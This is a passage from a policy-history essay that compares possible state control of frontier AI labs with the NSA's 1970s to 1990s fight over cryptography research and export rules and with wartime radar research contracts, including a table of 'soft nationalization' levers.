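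Talent is spread around the world too. After their unreleased models found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats the American controls on advanced chips as a warning, because by its account China came closer to the frontier during three years of tightening. Chinese open-weight models had under 2 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024, and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and may care most about price, so these figures are better evidence of demand than of who has the best model.

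Proponents also expect businesses that need AI to press the government to let them have it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges officials to abandon export controls that miss their aims and do serious damage, and to let cyber-defense tools spread widely. In an R Street Institute article against state control, Adam Thierer argues that competing firms discover what works, and that officials who choose the technical solutions in advance would stop that search. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation to public shareholdings such as the 50 percent stake in large AI companies that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. If he is right, a country that nationalized its labs would fall behind rivals that did not, which would give its government a reason to give up control.

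The comparison with cryptography became topical in June 2026, when the government used export controls to bar foreigners, inside or outside the United States, from Anthropic's most powerful models. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* treats the order as a de facto ban because Anthropic withdrew the models from its American customers as well. The models returned on July 1. Export controls had governed encryption software for decades, but this order made the models unavailable at once and lasted less than three weeks.

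### What public-key cryptography does

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford showed how to agree on a key over a line that anyone can tap. The two sides openly choose a prime number *p* and a smaller number *g*. Each side picks a secret number, raises *g* to that power, divides by *p* and sends only the remainder. Each then raises the number it receives to its own secret power and divides by *p* again, and both get the same remainder. If *p* is 23, *g* is 5 and the secret numbers are 6 and 15, the two sides send 8 and 19, and both end up with 2. An eavesdropper would have to work back from 8 to 6, or from 19 to 15. This is easy with small numbers, but nobody in the 1970s knew a practical way to do it when *p* had hundreds of digits. In 1977, Ronald Rivest,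 Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a related system, RSA. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published number, but only someone who knows that number's two prime factors can read it.

The NSA gathered intelligence by reading other governments' messages. The cost of delivering keys had helped confine strong encryption to armies and foreign ministries, and many governments used weak systems without knowing it. Public-key methods removed much of that cost. The agency accepted that Diffie and Hellman had never seen classified material but regarded their technique as classified anyway, according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine. British government mathematicians had found the same methods a few years earlier and kept them secret.

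### The Data Encryption Standard

By then the NSA was involved in civilian cryptography at the invitation of the National Bureau of Standards, which set technical standards for federal computers. In 1973 the Bureau asked companies for a cipher to protect unclassified government data, but the offers were poor. IBM had a cipher called Lucifer, which it was adapting for banks after Lloyds Bank in London asked for a way to secure its cash machines. The NSA gave IBM's Walter Tuchman a security clearance and worked with him on a modified version of Lucifer.

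*American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson 1998), an internal NSA history that the agency partly declassified in 2007, describes disagreement about whether to help at all. A good public cipher would protect American data but might also protect foreigners' messages. After the agency decided to take part, its staff discussed how to limit the damage. A single standard appealed to them partly because it might drive out competing ciphers and leave the NSA with fewer to worry about.

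The length of the key became the main issue. An attacker with no better method must try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. IBM had planned on 64 bits and the NSA wanted 48, which would have made the search about 65,000 times shorter than with 64. They settled on 56. Hellman and Diffie protested that a rich attacker could build a machine to search all the keys. At a government workshop in August 1976, most participants estimated that the machine would cost $10 million to $12 million to build. They thought it would take two to ten years to build and six months to ten years to run.

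The standard took effect in July 1977, amid charges that the NSA had also hidden a "trap door" in it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) rejected these charges. The committee concluded that IBM had designed the cipher and made the decisions, though the NSA had convinced the company that a shorter key was enough. Most of the scientists the committee consulted thought the standard would be safe for at least five to ten years. In 1979 Admiral Bobby Inman, who ran the NSA, called the claim that the agency had weakened the standard "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs considers Inman's denial misleading at best, given the bargaining over the key's length.

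Later evidence supports both sides. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a search machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. Diffie and Hellman were right that the key was too short, although the standard had by then lasted twice as long as the committee promised. The rest of the design held up better than its critics feared. In 1990 Shamir and Eli Biham published a powerful way of attacking ciphers and found the standard unusually resistant to it. IBM's Don Coppersmith later revealed that his team had known of the attack in 1974, designed against it and kept quiet at the NSA's request. At least two organizations therefore kept a mathematical idea out of the open literature for about sixteen years, which is evidence against the claim that mathematics cannot be kept secret.

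### Meyer's letter and Stanford's decision

In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Hellman's papers. He warned that its publications and an upcoming conference might break the arms-export regulations, which listed encryption equipment alongside weapons. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA.

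The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted alone, and Inman, who had just taken over the NSA, denied any attempt to suppress research. According to Johnson, Meyer had been pressing the same idea inside the agency, where it was one of several under discussion for keeping cryptography from going public. The committee's public summary omits this. Meyer may well have written without orders, but some of his colleagues had similar ideas.

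Hellman was due to present work with two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, at the Cornell University conference that October. He asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. In his memo, Hellman conceded that secrecy about codes had been enormously useful in the Second World War, but argued that computers had since created a commercial need for encryption and that weak civilian encryption was itself a threat to national security. He had also tried not to interfere with the NSA's work, but its staff would not tell him which subjects to avoid.

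Three days before the conference opened, Schwartz replied that publication was legal. He saw the arms-export law as the only real danger and thought a prosecution might not survive a First Amendment challenge. The Justice Department expressed the same doubt in an opinion the next year. Stanford would defend Hellman in court, but if he were convicted, it could not keep him out of jail. Schwartz thought a long case would be harder on students than on a tenured professor. Merkle and Pohlig still wanted to speak, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On October 10 they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers, and the government took no action.

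The physicists at the University of Pennsylvania had faced similar legal uncertainty in 1946 and had given way. Hellman had the support of his university and, as he later recalled, the press. It also helped that Congress had recently exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies and few people were inclined to trust the NSA.

### Secrecy orders and research grants

The government had firmer legal ground when inventors applied for patents. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had designed an encryption device, and in October 1977 the university applied for a patent. About six months later he received a secrecy order. If he told anyone but federal agents how the device worked, he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason or end date and mentioned no way to appeal (Wallerstein 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research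 with National Security Implications*).

Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. Newspapers reported both cases, and the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October. The law behind the orders did not change, and inventors who kept quiet about their orders could not expect the government to lift them.

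The NSA also tried to influence cryptography research through its funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American university research, supported work in the field. Its lawyers had looked for a rule that reserved cryptography for the NSA and found none. In the spring of 1977, two NSA officials visited the foundation to ask for closer coordination. The NSF agreed to send the NSA proposals for technical comment, but it refused to let the NSA decide which to fund and would ignore any objection that came without reasons. The Office of Naval Research, which had also helped pay for the RSA work, was more cooperative and promised Inman that it would coordinate future grants with the NSA.

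Technical review did not always help the NSA. The agency had approved the proposal under which Rivest developed RSA, because the wording was so general that its reviewers missed the danger. In 1980 it tried to be more careful. Inman told the NSF that publishing the likely results of new proposals by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two apply to the NSA for funding instead. Adleman protested because he feared that the agency would classify his work.

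The NSF funded Adleman that December on the condition that he show the foundation anything that might need classification and wait up to sixty days before publishing it. MIT objected to the same wording for Rivest and negotiated a milder version. The university had done more than any other except Stanford to break the government's monopoly, but it already voluntarily sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, so it also thought the clause unnecessary.

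### How voluntary review worked

Inman had at first wanted a law, and his lawyers drafted a bill for a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison sentences for violators. Neither Congress nor President Carter's White House wanted more Pentagon control over trade or universities, and the bill did not advance. Inman had also begun to talk to his opponents. On a visit to Berkeley, he spent an hour making no progress with a hostile faculty. Then the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues to suppose that Inman was telling the truth about the danger and to say what they would do about it, and the discussion turned to compromises.

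This led the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF money. Its nine members included Hellman, Heyman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. They considered and rejected a compulsory system, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy the field needed. None of them had sought a security clearance for the task.

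In 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. The NSA would consult the professional societies and then define the subjects that concerned it. Authors working on those subjects could send the agency a manuscript when they submitted it to a journal. The NSA would return it promptly with any requests for changes, cuts or delay, and would explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even then the author was free to publish. Johnson nevertheless calls the plan "a procedure for prior restraint", a harsher description than most of its academic supporters would have accepted.

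Davida alone voted against it. He thought nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working code systems. He also expected a voluntary scheme to become a step toward a compulsory one, and he expected the NSA to cite the group's report as proof that cryptography needed controls.

The compulsory system was never adopted, and the NSA applied the voluntary one lightly. By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers. The NSA saw a security problem in two, and resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. In a separate case it helped Shamir get a secrecy order on a patent application lifted. But because authors sent papers to journals and the NSA at the same time, the agency still feared that a "blockbuster" paper could be published before anyone stopped it.

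The scheme lasted about a decade. In 1989 the NSA objected to Merkle's paper on fast encryption, and Xerox, his employer at the time, held it back. Someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, and nobody prosecuted him. Inman later said that the review "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

Wallerstein warned against copying the arrangement in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and an agency with the skill to judge them. A single large machine-learning conference now receives more than twenty thousand submissions, so the NSA could not review academic AI in this way. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the voluntary sharing of new models under the June 2026 order is closer in scale to the 1981 scheme.

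### From Clipper to the export reform

By the early 1990s the argument was about products rather than papers. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. The NSA had designed its cipher, which was secret and stronger than the Data Encryption Standard. Two government agencies would each keep half of every chip's key, and police with a court order could combine the halves and listen in.

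In a 1994 poll for *Time* and CNN, 80 percent of Americans opposed the plan, and foreign customers had an obvious reason not to buy a phone to which the US government held the key. The chip also had a flaw. It sent a block of data with each call so that police could recover the key, and the receiving chip would not work unless that block passed a 16-bit check. Matt Blaze of AT&T showed the same year that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which takes about 65,000 attempts, and then use the strong encryption without giving police access. Few people outside the government bought the phones.

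Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Colorado, had meanwhile written Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that brought public-key encryption to personal computers. It was released in June 1991, and copies appeared abroad within days. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, then dropped the case without charges in January 1996. By then, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book that anyone abroad could buy and scan, because the export rules did not cover printed books.

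Companies with more to lose obeyed the rules. For most of the 1990s they could easily export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, so Netscape made a strong version of its web browser for Americans and a weak one for the rest of the world. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message from the weak version in eight days using borrowed computers. Foreign firms were free to sell stronger encryption. A 1994 study that Johnson cites had already counted 1,952 encryption products in 33 countries.

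The government loosened its export controls on encryption in steps. It moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's milder rules in 1996, and it allowed 56-bit exports in 1998. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill to loosen the controls further, and courts in the Bernstein and Junger cases were starting to treat source code as protected speech. In January 2000, new rules let companies export retail encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single government review.

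The controls on encryption survived even though the mathematics had been public since 1976 and skilled people outside the United States had been working on it for much of that time. The controls gave way when online shopping and banking made strong encryption something that large American companies needed to sell. This history therefore supports the commercial argument more than the others that people now apply to AI. The commercial argument also transfers well, because AI companies already have the customers that encryption companies lacked in 1977.

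### The agency's case

The NSA had a valuable codebreaking ability to protect. In 1976, the year of Diffie and Hellman's paper, a panel led by William Perry, a future Secretary of Defense, told the agency that it stood "on the threshold of a cryptanalytic success" comparable to those of the Second World War. Because codebreakers depend on their targets' mistakes, some NSA officials even opposed new controls. They thought a public fight would draw attention to weak codes and prompt poorer countries to buy better equipment.

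Published theory could also shorten the life of American cipher machines. The government kept some in service for more than thirty years and was designing others to last until 2030. The agency could not explain exactly how published work threatened them without revealing what it knew. Academics took this silence for arrogance, which it may sometimes have been.

In January 1979, in the first public speech by an NSA director, Inman warned that the uncontrolled spread of cryptographic knowledge posed serious dangers and said the government might have to restrict the most sensitive work. He also accepted that it might have to leave most research unrestricted. This was a moderate position for an intelligence chief of the time, and the review scheme that followed was milder than what he had suggested.

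Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared, because foreigners adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had expected. He had also changed his mind about the remedy. After thieves took parts of the design of the F-35 fighter jet, he said that if he had the decision again, he would want to know how quickly strong encryption could reach companies. This comes close to Hellman's 1977 argument.

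Hellman later came to feel that he had acted partly from ego, choosing the fight because it would make a mark and then finding reasons for it. He would still have done most of what he did, but he recognized that deciding the same way could have led him to publish something as dangerous as a nuclear weapon. A good outcome in cryptography does not show that researchers who defy a security agency are usually right about the danger.

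### How much control failed

The government lost the fight over publication completely, but it had some success in limiting the use of encryption. Export rules kept strong encryption out of most mass-market software for years, and Americans often got the weaker version too, because companies could save money by making only one. Some of the weakness outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and web servers, including the one for the NSA's public website, into using the short "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, because programmers had never removed support for them.

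It is hard to say how much of the delay the export rules caused. Inman remembers "a supply but no demand", and people who faced no legal obstacle were also slow to encrypt. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over an encrypted connection did not reach half until early 2017. The rules probably mattered most in the 1990s, when engineers were building the web and could have made strong encryption standard from the start.

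The NSA also continued to influence cryptographic standards. Corrigan-Gibbs argues that after the quarrels of the 1970s, NSA officials turned from suppressing papers to standards and research funding, where they had far more power. Companies hesitate to use a cipher that the government has not approved, because customers may refuse it and other products may not work with it, so an agency that can shape the list of approved ciphers does not need to ban the others.

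The best-known example is Dual_EC, a method for producing random numbers that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the successor to the Bureau of Standards, approved in 2006. Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. Dual_EC uses two published points on a curve, *P* and *Q*, and multiplies both by a secret number *s* in each round. The result for *Q*, with 16 bits cut off, becomes the output, and the result for *P* becomes the next secret number. Anyone who knows a number *d* such that *P* equals *d* times *Q* can take one output, try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits to recover *s* times *Q*, and multiply by *d*. This gives *s* times *P*, the next secret number, from which they can calculate every later output.

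The NSA had supplied *P* and *Q*. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the possible back door in 2007, but the method stayed in the standard. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had deliberately put a weakness in the standard. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. Nobody outside the agency has produced *d*, so the proof is incomplete, but an NSA research official conceded in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop support for the method had been "regrettable".

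Covert influence of this kind worked for several years but then did the agency considerable harm. The standards institute withdrew Dual_EC in 2014, and cryptographers became suspicious of anything the NSA recommended. An intruder also exploited the design in 2012 by changing the value of *Q* in firewalls made by the American company Juniper. Whoever chose the new value could probably read traffic passing through the firewalls, and Juniper didn't discover the change until 2015.

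The equivalent power in AI would be to decide which models count as dangerous and how to test them. Leicht notes in *Locked Down* that the June 2026 order assigns the NSA to define which models fall under national-security oversight. He expects officials to use their early access mostly for delay, by taking a little longer over each evaluation. This would resemble the export rules of the 1990s more than a seizure of the labs.

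Leicht also gives the best reason to doubt that AI will escape control as cryptography did. He considers encryption one of the few important technologies that a modern state tried and failed to control, and he thinks the state failed because encryption was so hard to contain. Zimmermann could write PGP at home and fit it on a floppy disk, while a frontier model needs data centers, scarce chips and enormous investment, all of which a government can restrict. The labs also depend on the government's goodwill, and Leicht observes that they already do much of what the administration asks, though no law requires it. Hellman went ahead in 1977 despite a warning from an NSA employee, but the leading labs paused their codebreaking research when the agency asked in the autumn of 2026.

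This objection applies mainly to developing new models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, as people copied PGP, and an export rule comes too late. A government that accepts the lesson of cryptography would therefore focus on the few companies at the frontier before they release anything. It can influence them with purchases as well as threats, because it is a very large customer.

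## The view that contracts will draw AI in, as they did wartime radar

Some forecasters expect the American government to become a customer of the frontier labs, then their adviser and overseer, until company and state are hard to tell apart. Shareholders would still own the labs, but officials would have a large say in what the labs build, whom they hire and who may buy their models.

Of the four research fields, wartime radar is the clearest precedent for this forecast, though the people who make it seldom mention radar. In June 1940 the federal government paid for little university research outside agriculture. It then brought in physicists through contracts, without taking over any universities. By October 1941, before the United States had entered the war, contracts from a single new agency had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists, according to *The World War II Crisis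 Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022).

### Soft nationalization

Cheng and Katzke (2024) gave the forecast its usual name in *Soft Nationalization*, an essay for the AI policy research group Convergence Analysis. They use the term to mean growing government control over a private industry through many separate policy tools, without full ownership. They expect officials to use more of these tools as national security concerns grow, and to nationalize a lab outright only as a last resort.

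The essay sorts the levers into thirteen sets, each running from mild to drastic. Many have precedents in other industries. The idea of stationing officials inside a lab, for example, comes from the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants.

| Lever | A mild form | A drastic form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Live data on a lab's operations | Permanent government liaisons inside the lab |
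| Management | Official advisers to the leadership | Government approval or choice of executives |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merging labs or teams into a federal agency |
| Development | Reporting of large training runs | A ban on research beyond set thresholds |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A government agency as the only distributor |
| Uses | Reports of use and misuse | Bans on particular applications |
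| Computing power | Reporting of large computing clusters | State ownership of the main clusters |
| Staff | Security clearances | Government employment, even conscription |
| Research | Classification of some results | Government ownership of inventions |
| Cybersecurity | Reports of security incidents | Compulsory audits by federal agencies |
| Containment | Testing in isolated computer systems | An off switch in federal hands |
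| Shares | A stake of 10 to 25 percent | A complete buyout |
| Profits | Limits on moving profits abroad | A cap on investors' returns |

Cheng and Katzke doubt that a new Manhattan Project will happen, partly because American policymakers credit private competition for the country's lead in AI, and partly because a takeover would meet enormous legal and financial resistance. They also think officials can get what security requires without a takeover. A reader of the essay objected that a government truly alarmed about superintelligence would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles. Cheng and Katzke replied that a government can exercise control without ownership. If it cares mainly about cyber operations, weapons and keeping technology from China, it could control those areas and leave the rest of the business alone. They added that officials might need three to five years to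 become as worried as AI researchers are, and would try milder measures in the meantime.

The reply is persuasive about the near future, but it leaves open what a frightened government would do at the end of that period. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because the table includes almost anything a government might do to an industry. Another reader objected that ordinary contracts and monitoring hardly count as any kind of nationalization, and the authors agreed.

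Their forecast predicts that control will grow step by step, which has been only roughly true. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies that train very large models to share their safety test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls the order the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but federal control grew again in 2026.

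Later writers have described the steps more specifically. The Cairo Review, which holds that soft nationalization is "already underway", describes three stages. Officials first learn what the labs are doing through reports and model evaluations. They then require permission for some training runs and releases. Finally, they integrate the labs into government operations, with classified development, secure facilities and priority for official work. The labs would end up much like defense contractors, privately owned but dependent on the state. Outright nationalization would follow only if these stages failed or there was a crisis.

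The Cairo Review also describes a role for cloud companies that Cheng and Katzke did not foresee. Press reports suggest that Amazon's cloud division warned officials about a way to bypass an Anthropic model's safeguards shortly before the government restricted the model in June 2026. A government needs fewer inspectors of its own if it can rely on companies for such warnings.

Some proposals would bring the state much closer to ownership. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States, its allies and the companies train frontier models together, starting with a pilot project and later merging the remaining efforts into it. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act might let a president direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model, which would give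 the government a monopoly without nationalizing any company. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this.

### Echoes from the upper atmosphere

Radar grew out of research on the upper atmosphere. In 1925 Gregory Breit, who would later organize the censorship of fission papers, and Merle Tuve wanted to measure the height of the electrically charged layer that reflects radio waves. They sent up short pulses from a Navy transmitter and timed the echoes. Radio waves travel 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, so an echo that returns after that time has come from 150 kilometers away. Radar measures the distance to an aircraft in the same way. Robert Watson-Watt, who started the British radar program in 1935, had also been studying the atmosphere.

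The armed forces soon took up the idea. The US Naval Research Laboratory first detected aircraft with radio pulses in December 1934, and the Army had a separate program in New Jersey. Britain and Germany also worked in secret, each unaware of how much its rivals knew. Few American academics took part before 1940. Radar was therefore already a military secret when they joined in large numbers, whereas fission research began in university laboratories and became secret later.

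The United States fell behind Britain and Germany in radar between the wars. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) attributes this partly to compartmentalized research with no central direction. The gap was smaller in equipment than in organization. When British and American officials compared their secrets in September 1940, one British radar set and one US Navy set were nearly identical. But Britain also had a chain of coastal stations that sent reports to the controllers of its fighter squadrons, and the Americans had nothing comparable.

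### The cavity magnetron and Loomis's committee

Researchers in all the programs wanted shorter waves, because these allow a narrow beam from a small antenna. A beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the dish. With 10-centimeter waves, a dish 75 centimeters across gives a beam about 8 degrees wide and fits in the nose of an aircraft. The 1.5-meter waves that British night fighters were using would need a dish more than 11 meters across to give the same beam. But the best American source of 10-centimeter waves produced about one watt, far too little for a useful radar.

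John Randall and Harry Boot of the University of Birmingham solved the problem in February 1940 with the cavity magnetron, which produced kilowatts of power. It is a copper block with a hot metal rod at its center and a ring of hollows around the rod. The rod gives off electrons, and a magnet makes them circle it. As the electrons pass the openings of the hollows, they set up rapid electrical oscillations inside, much as breath across the neck of a bottle makes the air inside vibrate. The size of the hollows sets the wavelength.

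That autumn Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the British government, led a mission to Washington with a magnetron and authority to reveal any British secret in exchange for American ones. The US Army and Navy agreed to the exchange but expected to learn little about radar. Bell Telephone Laboratories then tested the magnetron and measured an output of about 15 kilowatts. *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), the official history of American war research, called the magnetron "the most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores."

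Civilians decided what to do with it. Alfred Loomis, a wealthy lawyer who had turned to physics and kept a private laboratory at Tuxedo Park, New York, chaired a Microwave Committee with members from Bell, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry. In late September he invited the British to Tuxedo Park, where they agreed that radar for night fighters was the most urgent task. The committee belonged to the NDRC. Four leading scientists and administrators had proposed the NDRC to President Roosevelt that June, on their own initiative, because they thought the armed forces were unprepared.

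The circle of people and institutions involved was small. Karl Compton, one of the four, was president of MIT and headed the NDRC division that included Loomis's committee. That committee chose MIT for its new laboratory, though Compton was reluctant and stayed out of the formal decision. Gross and Sampat found that ten states received 90 percent of the agency's research spending. Its leaders expected criticism for this concentration but put speed first.

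### The wartime research contract

In 1941 the NDRC became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), under Vannevar Bush. The NDRC had decided from the start to pay other institutions for research rather than run its own laboratories. The contract it devised became a model for later federal research funding.

Civilian scientists managed the work at every level. Proposals could come from the agency's own sections, the armed forces or an Allied government. A committee on which the Army and the Navy had one seat each voted on them weekly, and Bush made the final decision. The contract set a problem and a date for the final report but left the method to the researchers, so they had great freedom from day to day. They usually began under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. Many contracts ran for only about six months, on the understanding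 that the agency would extend them if the work went well, which gave it regular chances to stop paying.

The contracts followed a rule of no loss and no gain. Universities recovered their direct costs and received an allowance for overhead, such as buildings and administration, according to Geiger. Companies were supposed to profit later from producing the equipment. The Harvard Crimson's *NDRC Led by Conant Formulates Research* counted about 1,100 such contracts in force in 1944, with 205 industrial organizations and 124 academic institutions.

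Patents caused more trouble, because the NDRC at first reserved the right to decide who would own any invention made with its money. Several companies refused to sign. They feared that the government would exclude them from inventions that grew out of years of their own research, or license those inventions to competitors. After long negotiations, the NDRC offered a "long form" clause that gave the contractor the first right to a patent and the government a free, permanent license for military use. The NDRC kept the original "short form" where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff and training, as it did for radar at MIT.

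By that test, frontier labs would have a strong claim to the long form, since they bring their own methods, computers and staff. The dispute also shows that companies could bargain successfully with the government in 1940, even as war approached.

Research contracts came with secrecy requirements, so the Army could bring its security rules to campuses it did not own. At a lunch in Boston in October 1940, about two dozen physicists signed secrecy agreements before Loomis and Compton told them what the new laboratory was for. Staff on classified work needed clearances, and the agency's divisions shared only the information the work required.

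### The Radiation Laboratory

The laboratory opened at MIT that November, months before its contract was final. Its founders called it the Radiation Laboratory to suggest that it worked on nuclear physics, which according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory seemed too immature to affect the war. Breit's committee was then keeping fission papers out of the journals because fission might affect the war.

Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester, ran the laboratory and gave its scientists considerable freedom. A steering committee of those scientists met weekly to set priorities and left the details to individual teams. The first contract was for $455,000. The total eventually reached about $107 million, roughly a fifth of everything OSRD spent and far more than MIT's academic budget.

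The MIT Radiation Laboratory grew from 30 physicists to almost 3,900 people by late 1945, according to the American Institute of Physics. MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives a lower peak of 3,500, with spending close to $4 million a month. The Radiation Laboratory developed more than 100 radar systems. MIT News credits it with constructing $1.5 billion worth of radar, but industry built that radar from the laboratory's designs. The American military bought a little over $3 billion of radar during the war, which fits the common estimate that the laboratory designed almost half of it.

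Radar's effect on the fighting is harder to measure. German submarines sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942 but only 9 in September and October 1943 combined. In those two months, aircraft with radar destroyed 25 submarines. Codebreaking, more escort ships and longer-range aircraft also helped reduce shipping losses.

Over time, it became harder to say where the laboratory's civilian research ended. In February 1941 the Army asked it to build experimental sets for aircraft, and it later made small batches whenever the services needed them quickly. Manufacturers sent engineers to Cambridge to learn each design, and researchers went to the factories to help with production. Others went to bases and battlefronts to train operators and work out tactics. Physicists at the front were still on a civilian payroll, but their work hardly differed from a technical officer's.

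Bush nevertheless insisted, in a 1968 foreword to Baxter's history, that OSRD's essential feature was its independence from military control. He was not a neutral witness, since he had run the agency and spent years defending its reputation, but the record of who chose the projects and set the methods largely supports him. The military had power mainly as a customer. It could decline to buy a device, and by 1945 very little of the laboratory's work had any other buyer.

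### The same contract for the bomb

OSRD also oversaw fission research, using the same kind of contract as it did for radar. It signed more than 100 fission contracts, worth $19 million, and by April 1943 it had spent $28 million on radar. In 1941, both programs had university physicists working under civilian managers. The Army took over the fission work on May 1, 1943, while radar stayed with OSRD until the end of the war.

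According to Gross and Sampat, the bomb project moved to the Army because the task had changed. Once the basic science was clear, the bomb needed enormous plants to make uranium and plutonium, and the Army could build them. Radar, by contrast, needed hundreds of different devices from many companies, and the designers had to stay in touch with users. OSRD had also changed the patent terms in fission contracts from the long form to the short form when a bomb began to look possible.

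In fission research, contracts were the first stage of a takeover, which weakens the idea that they are an alternative to one. A frontier lab that accepts government work on generous terms cannot be sure those terms will last if officials come to see its models as a single decisive weapon. It is better protected if they value its models for thousands of ordinary uses, as they valued radar.

### Closure, publication and new money

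The laboratory closed on December 31, 1945, and most of its staff went back to universities. Isidor Rabi, its associate director, had worried since the autumn of 1944 that Bell Laboratories would have the only full record of what they had learned, so he organized a series of books. Some colleagues objected to writing textbooks while American soldiers were dying in the Battle of the Bulge, but about 250 people stayed on after Japan's surrender to finish the series.

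McGraw-Hill published the series in 28 volumes, totaling more than 16,000 pages, after the Army and the Navy had checked each volume for secrets. Royalties went to the Treasury, and the publisher's copyright lasted only ten years. The books taught a generation of engineers about microwaves. They also described wartime work on silicon and germanium that helped lead to the transistor.

Part of the field stayed secret. Harvard had housed a sister laboratory of about 800 people that worked on jamming enemy radar. It published no comparable account because armed forces continued to guard their jamming methods closely. The two laboratories had the same patron and similar contracts, but how much each made public depended on how useful its knowledge would be to an enemy.

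The break in military funding was brief. In March 1946 the Army Signal Corps, the Navy's research office and the Air Materiel Command signed a joint contract with MIT. The contract gave the university's new Research Laboratory of Electronics its first research money and the Radiation Laboratory's surplus equipment, according to MIT News' *Lab's funding stemmed from postwar government contract*. Researchers there did a good deal of basic science and published much of it.

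Secret work returned on a large scale after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory in 1951 to develop air defenses, and took many of its first employees and project management methods from the wartime laboratory. The armed forces funded early computers in much the same way. Protests later led MIT to give up another weapons laboratory, but it kept Lincoln.

### Forman and Kevles on what the money did

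Around 1950 nearly all federal money for university physics came from the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission. Historians disagree about whether this changed the science itself. Paul Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that military money drew academic physics toward techniques and devices, and that physicists came to admire technical virtuosity more than understanding. In his account, the military was using physicists who believed they were only getting it to pay for research they wanted to do anyway, and few of them noticed the change in direction because nobody had ordered it.

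His main example was the family of devices that includes the atomic clock, the maser and the laser. The maser amplifies microwaves by drawing energy from molecules. Charles Townes of Columbia University thought of it on a park bench in Washington in 1951, while in town for a meeting of a Navy committee on very short radio waves. The armed services wanted such waves for radar and communications, and Townes wanted them to study molecules.

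Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that there was no true physics for military money to lure the field away from. In his view, physics is what physicists do, and it has always depended on the society that pays for it. He also saw the physicists as active participants who helped to build the postwar security state and advised it at the highest levels.

Kevles is right that Forman needed an account of how physics would have developed under other patrons, and nobody can give one with much confidence. But Kevles's own definition of physics as whatever physicists do is too broad, because it implies that no patron could distort the field, even one that paid only for missile guidance.

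Some of the best physics of the period does not clearly support either side. In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford, also at Columbia, used microwave methods from wartime radar to find a tiny discrepancy in the energy levels of hydrogen. Their result helped create the modern theory of how light and matter interact. Forman would expect the experiment's reliance on military techniques, but the discovery was as fundamental as any in the field.

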